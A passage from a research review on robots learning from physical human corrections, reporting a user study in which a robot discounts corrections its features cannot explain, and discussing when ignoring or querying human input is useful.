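In a second study, 12 other people corrected the robot in four tasks, using both this method and one with a fixed β. The cup was either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and the robot had a feature for each problem in one task but not in another. When the feature was missing, the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour with this method (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly, although 12 people may be too few to reveal a small loss in performance. Participants also reported having to undo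 fewer unwanted changes with this method (p = 0.0046), but didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

That last result is unsurprising, since ignoring a push protects what the robot has already learned but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. Discarding answers can also distort the result if some people's answers are harder to explain than others'. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, changed some majority verdicts by removing inconsistent annotators. Ignoring input is therefore most useful as a temporary measure, for instance when a robot works next to someone and a wrong update could cause harm. When there is time, the robot can stop and ask the person what they meant, as Bobu and colleagues suggest.
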